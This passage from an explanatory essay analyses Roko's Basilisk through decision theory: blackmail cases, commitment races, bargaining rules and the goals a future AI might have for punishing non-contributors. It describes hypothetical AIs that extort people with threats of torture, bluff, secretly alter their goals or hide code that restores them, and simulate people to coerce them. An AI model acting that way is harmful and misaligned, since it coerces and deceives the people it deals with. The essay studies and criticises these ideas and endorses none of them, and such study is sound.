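This ratio matters for the Basilisk because its punishment is supposed to be vastly worse than the contribution it demands. If the punishment were a billion times worse, refusing would be the better policy only if the AI wrongly threatened fewer than one refuser in a billion. A follower of functional decision theory therefore refuses a threat only when the threatener predicts her well enough, and the worse the punishment, the more accurate the prediction has to be.

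### What to do when the letter has arrived

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) imagines a person who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible. The victim is certain that nothing similar will ever happen to him again, so refusing would not deter anyone else. Schwarz thinks the victim would be insane not to pay. Someone who would refuse would probably not have been threatened, but this victim already has been, and he can no longer avoid that.

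Schwarz had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. He concedes that his verdict on the dollar is not much of an objection, since neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. He also accepts that people known to refuse will face fewer blackmailers over a lifetime. He thinks this gives an engineer a reason to build agents that refuse, but doesn't make refusing rational for someone who already faces the threat.

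The engineer could instead change what the agent wants. Suppose a man follows CDT but is so proud that submitting to a blackmailer would feel as bad to him as losing another $999,500. In the mechanical case, paying would then be worth −$1,000,500 to him and refusing −$1,000,000, so he refuses, and a blackmailer who knows him leaves him alone. Like Schelling's truly revengeful threatener, he is believable because of what he wants and needs no special decision theory.

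Schwarz adds a case in which functional decision theory seems to harm the people who follow it. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist in misery than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory had favoured childlessness, he would probably never have been born. He therefore has children, and ends up worse off than a follower of CDT who has none. He treats his own existence as depending on his choice, much like an AI that takes into account the worlds where nobody built it.

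Defenders replied in the comments below Schwarz's post. In January 2019 one argued that if the blackmailer never errs, a true refuser cannot receive the threat, so the case contradicts itself. If the blackmailer sometimes errs, the commenter said, refusers are rarely threatened and still do better on average. Schwarz answered that he had meant the case where the blackmailer can err. He preferred to judge a theory by how well its followers do in the situations they face, however those situations arose, though he couldn't prove that this was the right test.

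Another defender, dxu, suggested that the person reading the letter may not be the real target. Suppose the blackmailer makes her predictions by simulating people. Every simulated target reads a letter, but a real refuser gets one only when the blackmailer predicts wrongly, which happens 0.09% of the time. A refuser who is reading a letter is therefore probably in the simulation, where refusing protects the real person from blackmail. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was the real version of himself.

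The argument has other weaknesses. A blackmailer might predict people without simulating them. A commenter on a later critique also noted that someone who cares only about herself, and not about her copies, has a reason to give in. If she is in a simulation, it will end whatever she does, and if she is real, she is better off giving in.

### MacAskill's bomb

In that later critique, *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. It says that a person who knows for certain what each option will bring should take the one she likes best. He then describes a case where a follower of functional decision theory would violate it.

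Someone must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but it visibly contains a bomb that will burn whoever takes it to death. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she predicted that the person would take the right-hand box. Otherwise, she would have left the left-hand box empty. Her predictions were wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. Nobody else is left in the universe, so no one will learn what the person did.

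Under functional decision theory, she takes the left-hand box, which contains the bomb. As a policy, this saves her $100 and carries a 1 in 10^24 risk of burning to death. Judged in advance, the policy is worthwhile unless she considers such a death worse than losing $10^26. MacAskill thinks a theory that leads to this choice must be wrong, since she can see the bomb.

Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft, compared the complaint to that of a gambler who takes an excellent bet, loses at odds of a trillion trillion to one, and then calls the bet irrational. He judges a policy by its expected value under the prior. Judging policies this way also helps with a technical objection that Schwarz and MacAskill both raise. Functional decision theorists have to suppose that a fixed procedure gives an output it doesn't give, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a mathematical falsehood.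 Demski admits this is a grave difficulty. But for a single agent with well-defined odds, an updateless theory needs only a list of policies and the prior, and it still favours refusing.

MacAskill prefers to assess acts and dispositions separately, using CDT for both. Paying the blackmailer can then be the right act even though it is right to be the sort of person who refuses. Demski replies that this distinction doesn't remove the conflict. A follower of CDT who could choose a decision procedure for later problems would often choose something like functional decision theory, whereas a follower of functional decision theory would keep her own.

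*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented functional decision theory in the *Journal of Philosophy*, but the two sides still disagree about what someone who refuses blackmail should do when a blackmailer threatens her by mistake.

Schwarz's victim pays because he knows that the threat is real, but in Roko's argument no letter arrives. Someone who worries about the Basilisk has only imagined a threat, and she doesn't know whether any AI will carry it out. She could consistently agree with Schwarz that his victim should pay the dollar and still give the AI nothing, if she thinks the chance of punishment is negligible.

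### Threateners who don't pick their targets

Refusing protects people in these cases because the blackmailer threatens only those she expects to pay. If she started the program whatever she predicted, a refuser would lose $1,000,000 and a payer would lose $1,000, so even a follower of functional decision theory would pay. Someone who can't tell which kind of blackmailer they face should pay if more than one in a thousand would start the program regardless. An AI that punishes as an end in itself might also make its threat whatever it predicts.

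Yudkowsky and Soares claim that their theory does best only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. Critics often invent unfair ones. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a post of June 2026, describes a hypothetical government that tortures everyone who believes the theory. A reader objects that one could invent such a government for any theory. But an AI that punishes every non-contributor poses a fair problem, because it responds to what people did. Someone who was sure that such an AI was coming could not dismiss the threat as unfair to her decision theory.

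An optimising AI might also have to threaten people as a group. In the earlier example of a thousand people, a policy of punishing brings in 20 extra contributors, worth 2,000, and the AI loses 880 by punishing the 880 people who still refuse. If it could identify the 20, it could threaten them alone, keep the full 2,000 and punish nobody. If it knows only how people respond on average, it has to threaten everyone and punish the 880 in order to persuade the 20.

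One person's refusal may therefore not protect her. But if 12 of those 20 also refused, the policy would bring in only 800 and the AI would lose 892 by punishing people, so the AI would do better to drop the threat. If the 20 think alike, a logical decision theorist among them has a reason to refuse on behalf of the whole group.

### If refusing can be settled first, so can threatening

In the mechanical case, the blackmailer finds out what her target would do and then decides whether to make the threat. She could instead settle on threatening people whatever they would do, and leave them to adapt to her. The table gives the blackmailer's result first and the target's second.

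| | Target would pay | Target would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer threatens only likely payers | +$1,000, −$1,000 | $0, $0 |
| Blackmailer threatens regardless | +$1,000, −$1,000 | −$1,000,000, −$1,000,000 |

The blackmailer does best to be selective about whom to threaten when the target firmly refuses to give in, and the target does best to give in when the blackmailer will threaten regardless of the response. Both outcomes are stable, and each side prefers the one in which the other adapts.

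Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, calls the resulting contest a commitment race. He considers agents who choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they usually submit to any believable threat. When two of them meet, the one who commits first can control the other, like the driver in Schelling's example who can no longer stop.

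Committing "first" here means committing before learning of the other agent's commitment, regardless of which agent acts earlier in time. An agent that learns of the other's commitment before making its own gives way, so an agent can gain by committing before it has thought about what others might do. Roko's frightened donor instead works out what a future AI might demand and then adjusts her behaviour to it, even though she lives before the AI does.

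If each side commits without knowing what the other has committed to, the result may be a disaster. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullying, but define a fair demand by different rules from bargaining theory. The Nash rule picks the division that maximises the product of the two gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. If the AIs are dividing $10 and the second has no use for more than $5, the Nash rule gives each of them $5, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the first $6.67 and the second $3.33. If each adopts the rule that favours it, they demand a total of $11.67, and each regards the other as a bully. Kokotajlo was not certain that this would be a serious problem in practice, but he thought the stakes were high enough to justify much more work on it.

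### Accepting an unfair demand five times in six

Yudkowsky replied that only agents who behave foolishly towards a committed opponent get caught in such races. His example is the ultimatum game, in which two players divide $10 and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Suppose he thinks $5 each is fair, and the other player demands $6. He would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. At exactly 5/6, demanding $6 would earn the other player an average of $6 × 5/6, or $5, so at any lower probability they would do better to ask for $5. He would apply the same rule to larger demands.

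| Demand | Chance of agreeing (just below) | Demander's average | Yudkowsky's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% (always agrees) | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83.3% | $5.00 | $3.33 |
| $8 | 62.5% | $5.00 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 55.6% | $5.00 | $0.56 |

Committing to the demand earlier doesn't help the other player, because the response depends only on the size of the demand. The method is also less destructive than refusing outright when people honestly disagree about what is fair. In the example of the two AIs, the second could agree to the demand for $6.67 just under 75% of the time. They would fail to reach a deal about a quarter of the time, but would not be locked into a war.

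Unlike in a division of $10, the target of a pure threat would have been content if the threatener had never appeared. The fair outcome therefore gives the threatener nothing, and the target should give in so rarely that the threatener gains nothing on average by threatening her. In the example where a contribution is worth 100 to the AI and punishing one person makes it 1 worse off, a target who gives in with probability p is worth 100p − (1 − p) to the AI on average. This is negative when p is below 1/101, or about 1%, so here Yudkowsky's approach means refusing almost every time.

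A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* objects that such a schedule is itself a commitment made in advance, and asks why a player who can publish one would not choose a greedier one, such as agreeing with a probability equal to the square of the share on offer. Under that schedule, the other player would do best to offer two-thirds, which would be accepted only four times in nine, so the greedy player would average $2.96 instead of $5. But a player could instead declare that $8 is his fair share and penalise smaller offers by Yudkowsky's method, and the other player would then do best to offer $8. The method therefore discourages unfair demands only once there is some agreement about what is fair.

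Yudkowsky expected a correct version of his reasoning to cover every case, but he didn't supply one. Kokotajlo answered that agents who deserve to be called rational would probably handle such situations well, but he was less confident about the AIs people will actually build. Another participant, who had worked on the problem since 2009, did not know how to turn the reasoning in this one game into a general decision theory.

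*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about superintelligent AI, questions whether there is a race and argues that agents have plenty of time to think before they commit. On this view, an agent must commit before it reads the other players' commitments by simulating them, and before it has used so much computation on its decision that nobody else could simulate it. This is plausible for two superintelligences that can examine each other, but it doesn't settle which standard of fairness they would adopt after thinking it over.

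### Whether people can refuse

People are not known to follow any of these theories. MacAskill writes that his brain couldn't handle the calculations, and that he relies on rules of thumb instead. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a July 2026 post, offers a rule that people might be able to use. A person resolves once, in advance, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to doing. If a near-perfect predictor then demands $100 to keep an embarrassing secret, she refuses. She can agree with Schwarz that refusing is irrational at that moment and still refuse, because she is keeping a commitment rather than making a new calculation.

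The post compares this to deciding at night to get up early and then getting up. It leaves open whether anyone could keep such a resolution with their life at stake. Kokotajlo's experience suggests another difficulty, which is that people who commit themselves before they understand the subject may commit to the wrong thing. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he later wrote that he was glad he had been unable to bind himself.

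Refusing the Basilisk is much easier than refusing to pay when a program is already running. The threat is meant to extract contributions, so a person refuses by not letting it change what she does with her time and money. She doesn't need a decision theory for this. An optimising AI has no more to gain from threatening someone who has never heard of the argument, or who finds it silly, than from threatening a convinced follower of functional decision theory.

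An anxious person may worry that her resolve is too weak. On the figures above, she would be worth threatening if she gave in to a real threat more than about 1% of the time. If punishing her took a hundredth as much from the AI, that limit would fall to about 0.01%, and few people could be sure of giving in so rarely. But, as in the earlier calculations, her lapses give an optimising AI a reason to punish her only if she would give in less often to a bluff than to a real threat.

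## How the AI's goal changes the argument

Refusing to contribute can work against an optimising AI because such an AI gains nothing by threatening someone it cannot influence. If the AI wants non-contributors to suffer, refusing gives it a motive to punish. For each goal the AI might have, the questions are whether it would follow through, whether it would need acausal reasoning to do so, whether contributing would protect anyone, and why anyone would build such an AI.

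### An indifferent AI

The usual example of an AI that is indifferent to people is one that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. Its only loss from punishing someone is the resources it could have turned into paperclips. In the earlier threat calculation, a contribution was worth 100 to the AI, punishing one person made it 1 worse off, and 10% of people would have contributed anyway. A policy of punishing therefore benefited the AI if it raised the share of contributors by at least about 0.9 percentage points.

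An AI that is indifferent to people has no moral objection to torturing them, but it still needs a reason to do so. A paperclip AI that follows causal decision theory would not waste material on torturing people whose chance to help has passed. One that follows a logical decision theory would still do best by bluffing, unless people could tell a bluff from a real threat.

Contributors would also need some reason to think that the AI would spare them. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, point out that a successful blackmailer has to convince the victim both that refusing will bring harm and that complying will prevent it. A paperclip AI would ordinarily turn everybody into paperclips, including contributors. Suppose that keeping one contributor alive lowers the AI's payoff by 2. The policy is then better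 for the AI than sparing nobody only if it raises contributions by about 1.1 points instead of 0.9. That difference hardly matters to the AI, but the contributor now has to rely on a second commitment, to spare her, which the AI has no causal reason to honour once it has her money.

Nobody wants the universe turned into paperclips, so people would probably build this AI only by mistake, while trying to build something else.

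### A benevolent AI

Roko had a different AI in mind, one whose goal is for people to live well. *Roko's basilisk* contrasts it with the malicious machines of fiction, such as HAL and Skynet, because it is the AI that people would get if everything went right. Any suffering it inflicts works against its own goal, so the loss from punishing one person, c, includes that suffering as well as the resources used.

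With b = 100 and 10% of people contributing anyway, the threat has to achieve the following before the policy breaks even.

| Cost of punishing one person (c) | Required rise in contributors, in percentage points | People left to punish, per thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 891 |
| 10 | 8.2 | 818 |
| 100 | 45 | 450 |
| 1,000 | 82 | 82 |

In the bottom row, the threat has to work on about nine in ten of the people who would otherwise have refused. Even a large loss from each punishment does not rule out the policy, because an AI that everybody obeys never has to punish anyone. But a benevolent AI would also have to count the contributors' fear and lost income, which would occur even if the threat worked perfectly.

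Roko could reply that b should be much larger too. If more than 150,000 people die every day, about 100 die every minute. If each unit stands for one life, b = 100 could represent a contribution that brings the AI forward by one minute. On that scale, c = 1,000 means punishing one donor is as bad as a thousand deaths. If her contribution would bring the AI forward by an hour, b rises to about 6,250, and the required increase falls from 82 points to about 12. With Roko's figure of 10^50 lives at stake, almost any amount of suffering could seem justified.

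One objection in *Roko's basilisk* lowers b again. If the AI can reconstruct dead donors well enough to punish them, it can presumably also reconstruct the people who died during the delay, which would make their deaths a much smaller loss. If it could bring back nine-tenths of the people who died in that extra minute, the contribution would be worth only 10 lives, and with c = 1,000 the threat would have to raise contributions by 89 points out of a possible 90. However, the objection applies only to delay. Roko also worried that a catastrophe might prevent the AI from ever existing, in which case it could not bring anybody back.

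### Would benevolence permit it?

These sums assume that the AI may trade one person's torture against other people's lives, as Roko's utilitarian AI does. Yudkowsky denied that a benevolent AI would. In a comment quoted in *Roko's basilisk*, he put the probability that a friendly AI would torture people who had not helped it at "~0". He added that if he had ever expected an AI design to do this, he would have built a different one. Roko had also recommended building a different AI, so the two agreed on not building an AI that tortured its supporters, but disagreed about whether an AI pursuing CEV would do so.

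Yudkowsky's other writing gives Roko some support. He had argued that one should torture a person for 50 years if this would keep specks of dust out of enough people's eyes. Anyone who accepts that cannot also hold that no benefit could justify torture. But in the dust example, the torture is guaranteed to prevent the specks. The AI's punishment comes after the contributions, so it has a benefit only if the acausal part of Roko's argument works. A person can therefore accept torture in the dust example and still think that the AI's torture would achieve nothing.

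Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* suggests the opposite. It describes a city whose happiness depends on the torture of one child, and most readers would not want to live there. An AI that acted on what people would want after reflection would have to take this reaction into account. It might conclude that better-informed people would stop objecting, but it would need grounds for thinking so. Yudkowsky's view of CEV is therefore more plausible, although his near-zero probability is a judgement about a procedure that nobody has carried out. Roko's view is more plausible for an AI that simply adds up welfare and has no rule against using people in this way, so his warning applies to anyone who would build that kind of AI and call it benevolent.

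If human values rule out torture altogether, c is effectively unlimited, and the AI could adopt the policy only if it were certain that nobody would refuse.

### Two ways of wanting to punish

*Roko's basilisk* observes that the ordinary reasons for punishment, such as deterrence and rehabilitation, do not seem to apply to people from the distant past. To a newcomer, the AI appears to want revenge, which, according to the same source, one would not expect of a purely logical being. But logic does not determine what an agent wants. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which Miller and colleagues discuss, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. If so, a superintelligent AI could want revenge just as it could want to make paperclips.

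A goal that includes punishment can take two forms. An AI with a *gain goal* gains v units of utility for every non-contributor it punishes, while an AI with a *loss goal* loses w units for every non-contributor it leaves unpunished. Suppose v and w are both 3, and punishing one person uses resources worth 1 unit to the AI.

| Non-contributors | Gain goal, punishes all | Gain goal, spares all | Loss goal, punishes all | Loss goal, spares all |
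|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | +200 | 0 | −100 | −300 |
| 900 | +1,800 | 0 | −900 | −2,700 |

Each AI is better off by 2 for every person it punishes, so both carry out the punishment under CDT. An observer could not tell them apart by their behavior. Neither needs a precommitment or a link between its decisions and anyone's predictions.

The two punishing AIs differ in how many non-contributors they want. The AI with the loss goal would prefer none, since it can never do better than zero, so it has good reason to want people to know its goal before they choose. The AI with the gain goal profits from non-contributors and doesn't want to deter them. An optimising AI's best bluff is to seem dangerous and then punish nobody, whereas the AI with the gain goal would do better to seem harmless and then punish every non-contributor. If its goal counts simulated people, it might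 even create some who foresee it and refuse to contribute, in order to punish them as well.

An AI that counts punishment as a gain still has one use for contributors, because it cannot punish anyone unless it exists. Suppose it has a 50% chance of existing and would then have 900 people to punish, at a gain of 2 each, so its expected gain is 900. If a threat turned 20 of those people into contributors, the AI would have 880 left to punish. Its expected gain would rise to about 915 if their help raised its chance of existing to 52%, but fall to about 898 if the chance rose only to 51%. Only an AI that takes into account worlds where it doesn't exist would make this calculation, and one that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would not.

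Refusing does not remove either AI's motive to punish. In mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer leaves a known refuser alone because threatening him would be a waste, but here the refusal itself gives the AI a reason to punish. Suppose the AI also values contributions at 100 and chooses by policy. With either form of the goal, it would still punish people if doing so reduced the share of contributors by less than about 1.8 percentage points. So if Gerard was right in 2010 that threats would turn people against the project, the AI might punish them anyway.

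If the AI's desire to punish is too weak to justify punishment by itself, acausal reasoning can provide the additional reason it needs. If v is 0.5 and c is 1, punishing someone leaves the AI 0.5 worse off, so under CDT it doesn't punish. An AI that follows a logical decision theory might still punish, and the threat would need to raise contributions by only about 0.45 points, instead of 0.9, to justify doing so.

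The goal also changes the argument about simulated copies. An optimising AI has no use for torturing a copy if the original person doesn't care what happens to it. If the AI's goal is to punish, that goal determines whether the copy counts, regardless of the person's view. A person who doesn't care about her copy would have no selfish reason to contribute, but the AI might still torture the copy.

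### Rewards and just deserts

An AI's goal could also be to reward the people who helped build it. If it follows CDT, it will reward a contributor whenever it values doing so more than the resources it takes, even though her help is already in the past.

In Roko's post, donors could hope only to escape punishment, not to be rewarded. *Roko's basilisk* remarks that a future with a cruelly punishing superintelligence would be unappealing even to the people it spared. An AI that rewarded its helpers would be making an offer instead of a threat, provided it did not take the reward from those who refused to help. But a benevolent AI might not favour its helpers. As JoshuaFox noted in the 2014 thread, an AI that was friendly to all humanity might share its efforts equally among everyone.

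The AI might instead regard retribution as just. Retributivists hold that wrongdoers deserve to suffer in proportion to what they did, whether or not any good comes of it. An AI with this view would still have a reason to punish when it is too late to change anything. Its goal resembles the loss goal, except that the loss from leaving someone unpunished depends on her guilt. If that loss is 3 for a fully guilty person, it is 0.6 for someone with a fifth of the guilt, and punishing her is not worthwhile if the punishment itself means a loss of 1.

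Such an AI would first have to decide that failing to help create it was a serious wrong. *Roko's basilisk* cites the novelist Charles Stross, who thought that people alive now could have only a very indirect role in creating a superintelligence that arose through repeated improvements to an earlier program. He compared holding an individual responsible for its late arrival to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for failing to foresee her descendant. Retributivists would also normally excuse someone who doubted that the AI was possible or honestly believed that the project was dangerous.

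A retributive AI would also pick different victims from Roko's, which would punish the less generous donors. An AI judging by guilt would start with people who understood the problem and gave nothing. It might give little credit to people who contributed out of fear, and it could treat helping to build a machine that tortures people as a much worse offence than staying out. Roko called the punishment unjust, so he was not describing a retributive AI.

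### The goals compared

The table leaves aside reputation and any opponents who could still interfere with the AI.

| What the AI wants | Would it follow through? | Does it need acausal reasoning? | Would contributing protect anyone? | Why would anyone build it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something unrelated to people | Only if enough contributions depend on a real threat | Yes | Only if it also spares contributors | Probably by mistake |
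| Human welfare | Only if the benefit outweighs the suffering and its values permit torture | Yes | Probably no threat to escape | To make life better |
| To gain by punishing non-contributors | Yes, if v is more than c | No | Yes, if the goal exempts contributors | Revenge, fear of a rival group, or a mistake |
| Not to leave non-contributors unpunished | Yes, if w is more than c | No | Yes, if the goal exempts contributors | The same reasons, or to raise contributions |
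| To reward contributors | Yes, if it values the reward at more than the cost | No | No threat, but contributors gain | To get the reward |
| To give people what they deserve | Yes, if it considers refusing a serious enough wrong | No | Perhaps not, if fear was the only motive | A belief in retribution |

In the two rows for a punishing AI, it is easy to explain why the AI would follow through, but harder to explain how it came to have its goal. Builders could give it that goal deliberately, though the builders' game suggested that few people would have a reason to prefer that design to a harmless one. The goal might also develop for the reasons that make people vengeful, or the AI might give it to itself.

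### Vengeance as a commitment

Anger can make people carry out threats that would otherwise be empty. In *Passions Within Reason*, the economist Robert Frank proposed that emotions serve as commitment devices. A person who calculated calmly might decide that punishing a cheat was not worth it, but anger drives her to punish him anyway (Collins 2012, *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*). Guilt can similarly stop her from cheating when she would gain from it.

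Collins's *Emotions* gives an everyday counterpart to Schelling's truly revengeful threatener. A customer would lose 2 by complaining about bad service instead of keeping quiet, so the company can ignore her threat to complain. If complaining also gives her satisfaction worth 3, the company believes her and provides good service, so she never has to complain.

Frank also applied the idea to promises. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* retells Schelling's story of a kidnapper who wants to release his victim but fears that she will go to the police. She promises not to, but he has no reason to believe her, because she will lose nothing by breaking her word once she is free. Schelling suggested that she confess to a terrible crime so that each could report the other, but few victims have such a crime to confess. Frank argued that emotions can commit people to keeping their promises instead. An optimising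 AI that has promised to reward its builders is in the same position as the victim.

Nuclear deterrence raises the same difficulty. Retaliation cannot undo the damage of a first strike, so a purely forward-looking government might see no point in it. An enemy who thinks the survivors will want revenge has more reason to expect retaliation.

Frank thought that natural selection had favoured such emotions because they improved people's dealings with one another. In the same way, an agent could come to value punishment for its own sake because punishing was once useful. It may then go on punishing even when doing so can achieve nothing useful, just as people stay angry with the dead.

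The history that produced human anger would not obviously produce a Basilisk, though. A vengeful person benefits when others know that she is vengeful and treat her better because of it. If they cannot tell, she takes on the risk and effort of revenge without the protection. An AI that went through many dealings with other agents might develop a similar trait, if versions of it that retaliated did better than versions that didn't. But that process would favour revenge against agents who cheat or attack it, not against people who had merely failed to help before it existed. Those people could not have responded to the trait, so the AI's anger would extend to them only by accident.

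In *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, Ross and Dumouchel (2004) ask how much of Frank's theory holds if one rejects the game theory behind it. They argue that Frank has to rely on a version of the philosopher David Gauthier's "constrained maximisation", which other writers have criticised severely. Gauthier held that it can be rational to adopt a disposition to cooperate with similarly disposed people, and then to act on it even when cheating would bring a greater benefit. This is close to choosing by policy, and it faces much the same objection as functional decision theory.

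The criticism matters less for a punishing AI. If anger makes a person act against her own preferences, we have to explain why a rational agent would do that. But if anger changes her preferences so that she wants the other person to suffer, the ordinary calculation already favours punishing. The same is true for an AI with a gain goal or a loss goal.

### An AI that changes its own goal

Most agents have a reason to keep their goals. An AI that wants to make paperclips would judge a switch to thumbtacks by how many paperclips resulted, and would usually decide against it. Miller and colleagues discuss exceptions, quoting the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who suggested in 2008 that an AI might "add a term which encourages revenge even if it is costly" and then reveal this to an opponent. If the opponent believed it, the AI might never have to take revenge, and it would achieve more of its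 original goal.

They give three conditions that probably cover most cases of this kind. The AI must expect the change to better serve its old goal, it must care how other agents will treat it, and those agents must be able to see at least part of its new goal.

Roko's AI would meet none of these conditions in its dealings with past donors, who made their choices before it existed. An AI that follows CDT therefore has no more reason to rewrite its goal because of them than to rewrite its decision rule. Roko's AI is also supposed to be a singleton, and Miller and colleagues think an AI that quickly became the most powerful being in the universe would probably not change its goal.

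The AI might acquire a broader desire for revenge while preparing for opponents it had yet to meet. If it carelessly gave itself the goal of punishing everyone who had ever failed to help it, that goal would include the old non-contributors. A careful AI would leave them out, since punishing them would use resources and could not deter them. However, Miller and colleagues mention that an AI might treat life on Earth in a way meant to impress other powerful agents elsewhere. Cruelty to past refusers could help show that it carries out its threats. But they also think that agents prefer allies who care about treating their allies well, so kindness might make a better impression.

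The change would also have to be genuine. An AI gains most if others believe it has become vengeful when it hasn't. Other agents would know this and look for evidence that is hard to fake. Even a real change might not last, since the AI could hide a program that later restored its old goal. Yudkowsky's bluffing objection therefore applies to the AI's claimed goal, because people have to work out whether an AI that claims to want revenge really does.

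If the AI's goal really changed and nothing was set up to change it back, the AI would probably keep the new goal. Dropping the desire to punish would leave non-contributors unpunished, which would be a bad result by its new standard.

An AI can use the same method to resist threats. Miller and colleagues imagine one that changes its goal so that giving in to blackmail would be an enormous loss, and makes sure that potential blackmailers know. Like the proud man in Schwarz's example, it would refuse under CDT, and blackmailers would probably leave it alone. In another of their cases, a paperclip AI expects to meet enemies who will want to hurt it, so it publicly changes its goal to make itself hate green paperclips. The enemies then make green paperclips to torment it, and the universe ends up with more paperclips, as the AI originally wanted.

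An aversion to blackmail is hard to define. Suppose two agents have to divide $100 and get nothing if they disagree. Someone who refuses to accept less than $80 seems to be making a threat, but someone who insists on $50 is also threatening to leave them both with nothing. A barista who withholds a coffee until the customer pays isn't committing blackmail. If the AI defined blackmail too broadly, it would lose useful deals. If both agents had changed their goals so that they couldn't bear to get less than $80, they could never agree.

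Becoming unable to give in would not protect someone from an AI whose goal is to punish. The AI would count her as a non-contributor, so she would have made her own punishment certain.

### The avenger in popular versions

Popular retellings often describe an AI whose goal is to punish, without stating that goal. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (September 2026) presents an omnipotent AI that could "decide to punish" everyone who foresaw it and either opposed it or refused to take part. It doesn't mention decision theory or state a reason for the AI's decision. *Roko's basilisk* quotes a similar version from the television comedy *Silicon Valley*, in which a programmer agrees to work on an AI because he expects "our digital overlords" to punish those who didn't help.

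Versions in which the AI's goal is revenge are coherent without acausal reasoning, because the AI already has a reason to punish. But they leave out Roko's attempt to explain why an AI would punish anyone, so the reader has to suppose that somebody gave it that goal or that powerful beings are naturally vindictive.

Leaving the AI's goal unspecified also makes it unclear who would be in danger. Defector adds that people might expose their descendants to punishment as well as themselves. An optimising AI might threaten children to influence their parents, if such threats worked. A retributive AI would have no grounds for punishing a child who had done nothing wrong. An AI with a gain goal or a loss goal would punish the child only if its goal covered descendants.

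Defector objects that the story treats the future as already fixed and ignores that people can decide together not to allow such a technology. This objection is stronger against the avenger than against Roko's original AI, because people might build Roko's AI for its benefits without realising that it would punish anyone, whereas few would have a reason to build an avenger.

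## Many possible AIs and small probabilities, 2014 to 2026

A future AI that would punish non-contributors endangers a particular person only if somebody builds it, it identifies her and finds out what she did, and it carries out the punishment. If she has died by then, it also has to reconstruct her, and harm to the copy has to count as harm to her. These conditions apply whatever the AI wants and however it makes decisions.

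### The chain of conditions

The chance that all the conditions hold is the product of the separate chances, if each estimate assumes the earlier conditions hold. The figures below are invented and apply to someone who dies before the AI exists.

| Condition | Chance, if the earlier ones hold | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds an AI that might punish her | 10% | 1 in 10 |
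| It can identify and reconstruct her | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| Harm to the copy counts as harm to her | 50% | 1 in 200 |
| It follows through | 1% | 1 in 20,000 |

If she is still alive when the AI appears, it doesn't need to reconstruct her, so the question about copies doesn't arise. If it were also certain to identify her, her risk would be 1 in 1,000, twenty times as high.

In the 2026 discussion of acausal extortion, one commenter set out a similar chain and put the result at about 1 in 10 billion, give or take a factor of 100. The questioner thought that responding to the Basilisk could change the chance of a terrible outcome by more than 1 in 1,000. Another participant recalled that when someone asked Nate Soares whether a superintelligence could push the relevant probability below 1 in 10^24, he answered "Flatly: yes." Nobody had data that could settle the disagreement. Much of it was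 about whether the AI would follow through on its threat. The first commenter assumed that the AI would need something like anger to punish people who could no longer affect anything, while the questioner thought acausal reasoning would be enough.

A small probability of punishment isn't enough by itself to dismiss the threat. If the probability is 1 in 20,000 and contributing would remove the whole risk, then contributing is worthwhile when the punishment is more than 20,000 times as bad as contributing. The Basilisk's punishment has no obvious upper limit, so a frightened person can always imagine one bad enough to outweigh the low probability.

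### Whether she is already a copy

In another variant, the blackmailer runs many simulations of people who are thinking about the threat, so that none of them can tell whether she is the original or a simulation. *Is acausal extortion possible?*, a question posted on Less Wrong, describes an alien that does this. This doubt is called indexical uncertainty, meaning that a person doesn't know which of the world's inhabitants she is, even if she knows everything else about the world.

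Suppose she thinks there is a one in a million chance that the alien exists, and that it would run a billion copies of her. She could first ask how likely the alien is, then where she would be if it existed. Her chance of being a copy then stays just under one in a million. Alternatively, she could weight every possible person with her experiences by how likely that person's world is. The copies then outweigh the original by a thousand to one, so she would conclude that she is almost certainly a copy. Philosophers disagree about which method is right. The second, awkwardly, lets her make an imaginary blackmailer more worrying just by imagining that it runs more copies.

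The poster also argued that if the many-worlds interpretation is correct, the scenario is certain to happen in some branch. A respondent answered that she should weight each branch by its share of reality, and that this branch's share would be tiny. She thought that enough simulations could make up for that. But many-worlds would also guarantee branches where an alien rewards people for ignoring threats, so the guarantee gives her no reason to worry about one alien more than the other.

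The variant removes one condition from the chain. Someone who doesn't care what happens to a future copy of herself would still care if she were the copy, because the pain would be her own. The 2026 questioner added that the copies needn't be exact, only detailed enough not to notice that they are simulated, so the AI wouldn't need a complete record of anyone's brain.

The person threatened also doesn't need acausal reasoning. *Could Roko's basilisk acausally bargain with a paperclip maximizer?* describes a scenario in which a friendly AI simulates hostile ones and rewards any that spare humanity. A real paperclip AI might then spare humanity in case it is inside such a simulation. If sparing the solar system means giving up 1 unit of paperclips and the reward is a million units, it should do so whenever the chance of being simulated is above one in a million. The commenter Radford Neal pointed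 out that this is ordinary causal reasoning, since sparing the humans would cause the simulator to make more paperclips. Only the friendly AI's decision to set up the simulations seemed to need an acausal justification. The post's author agreed and edited the post.

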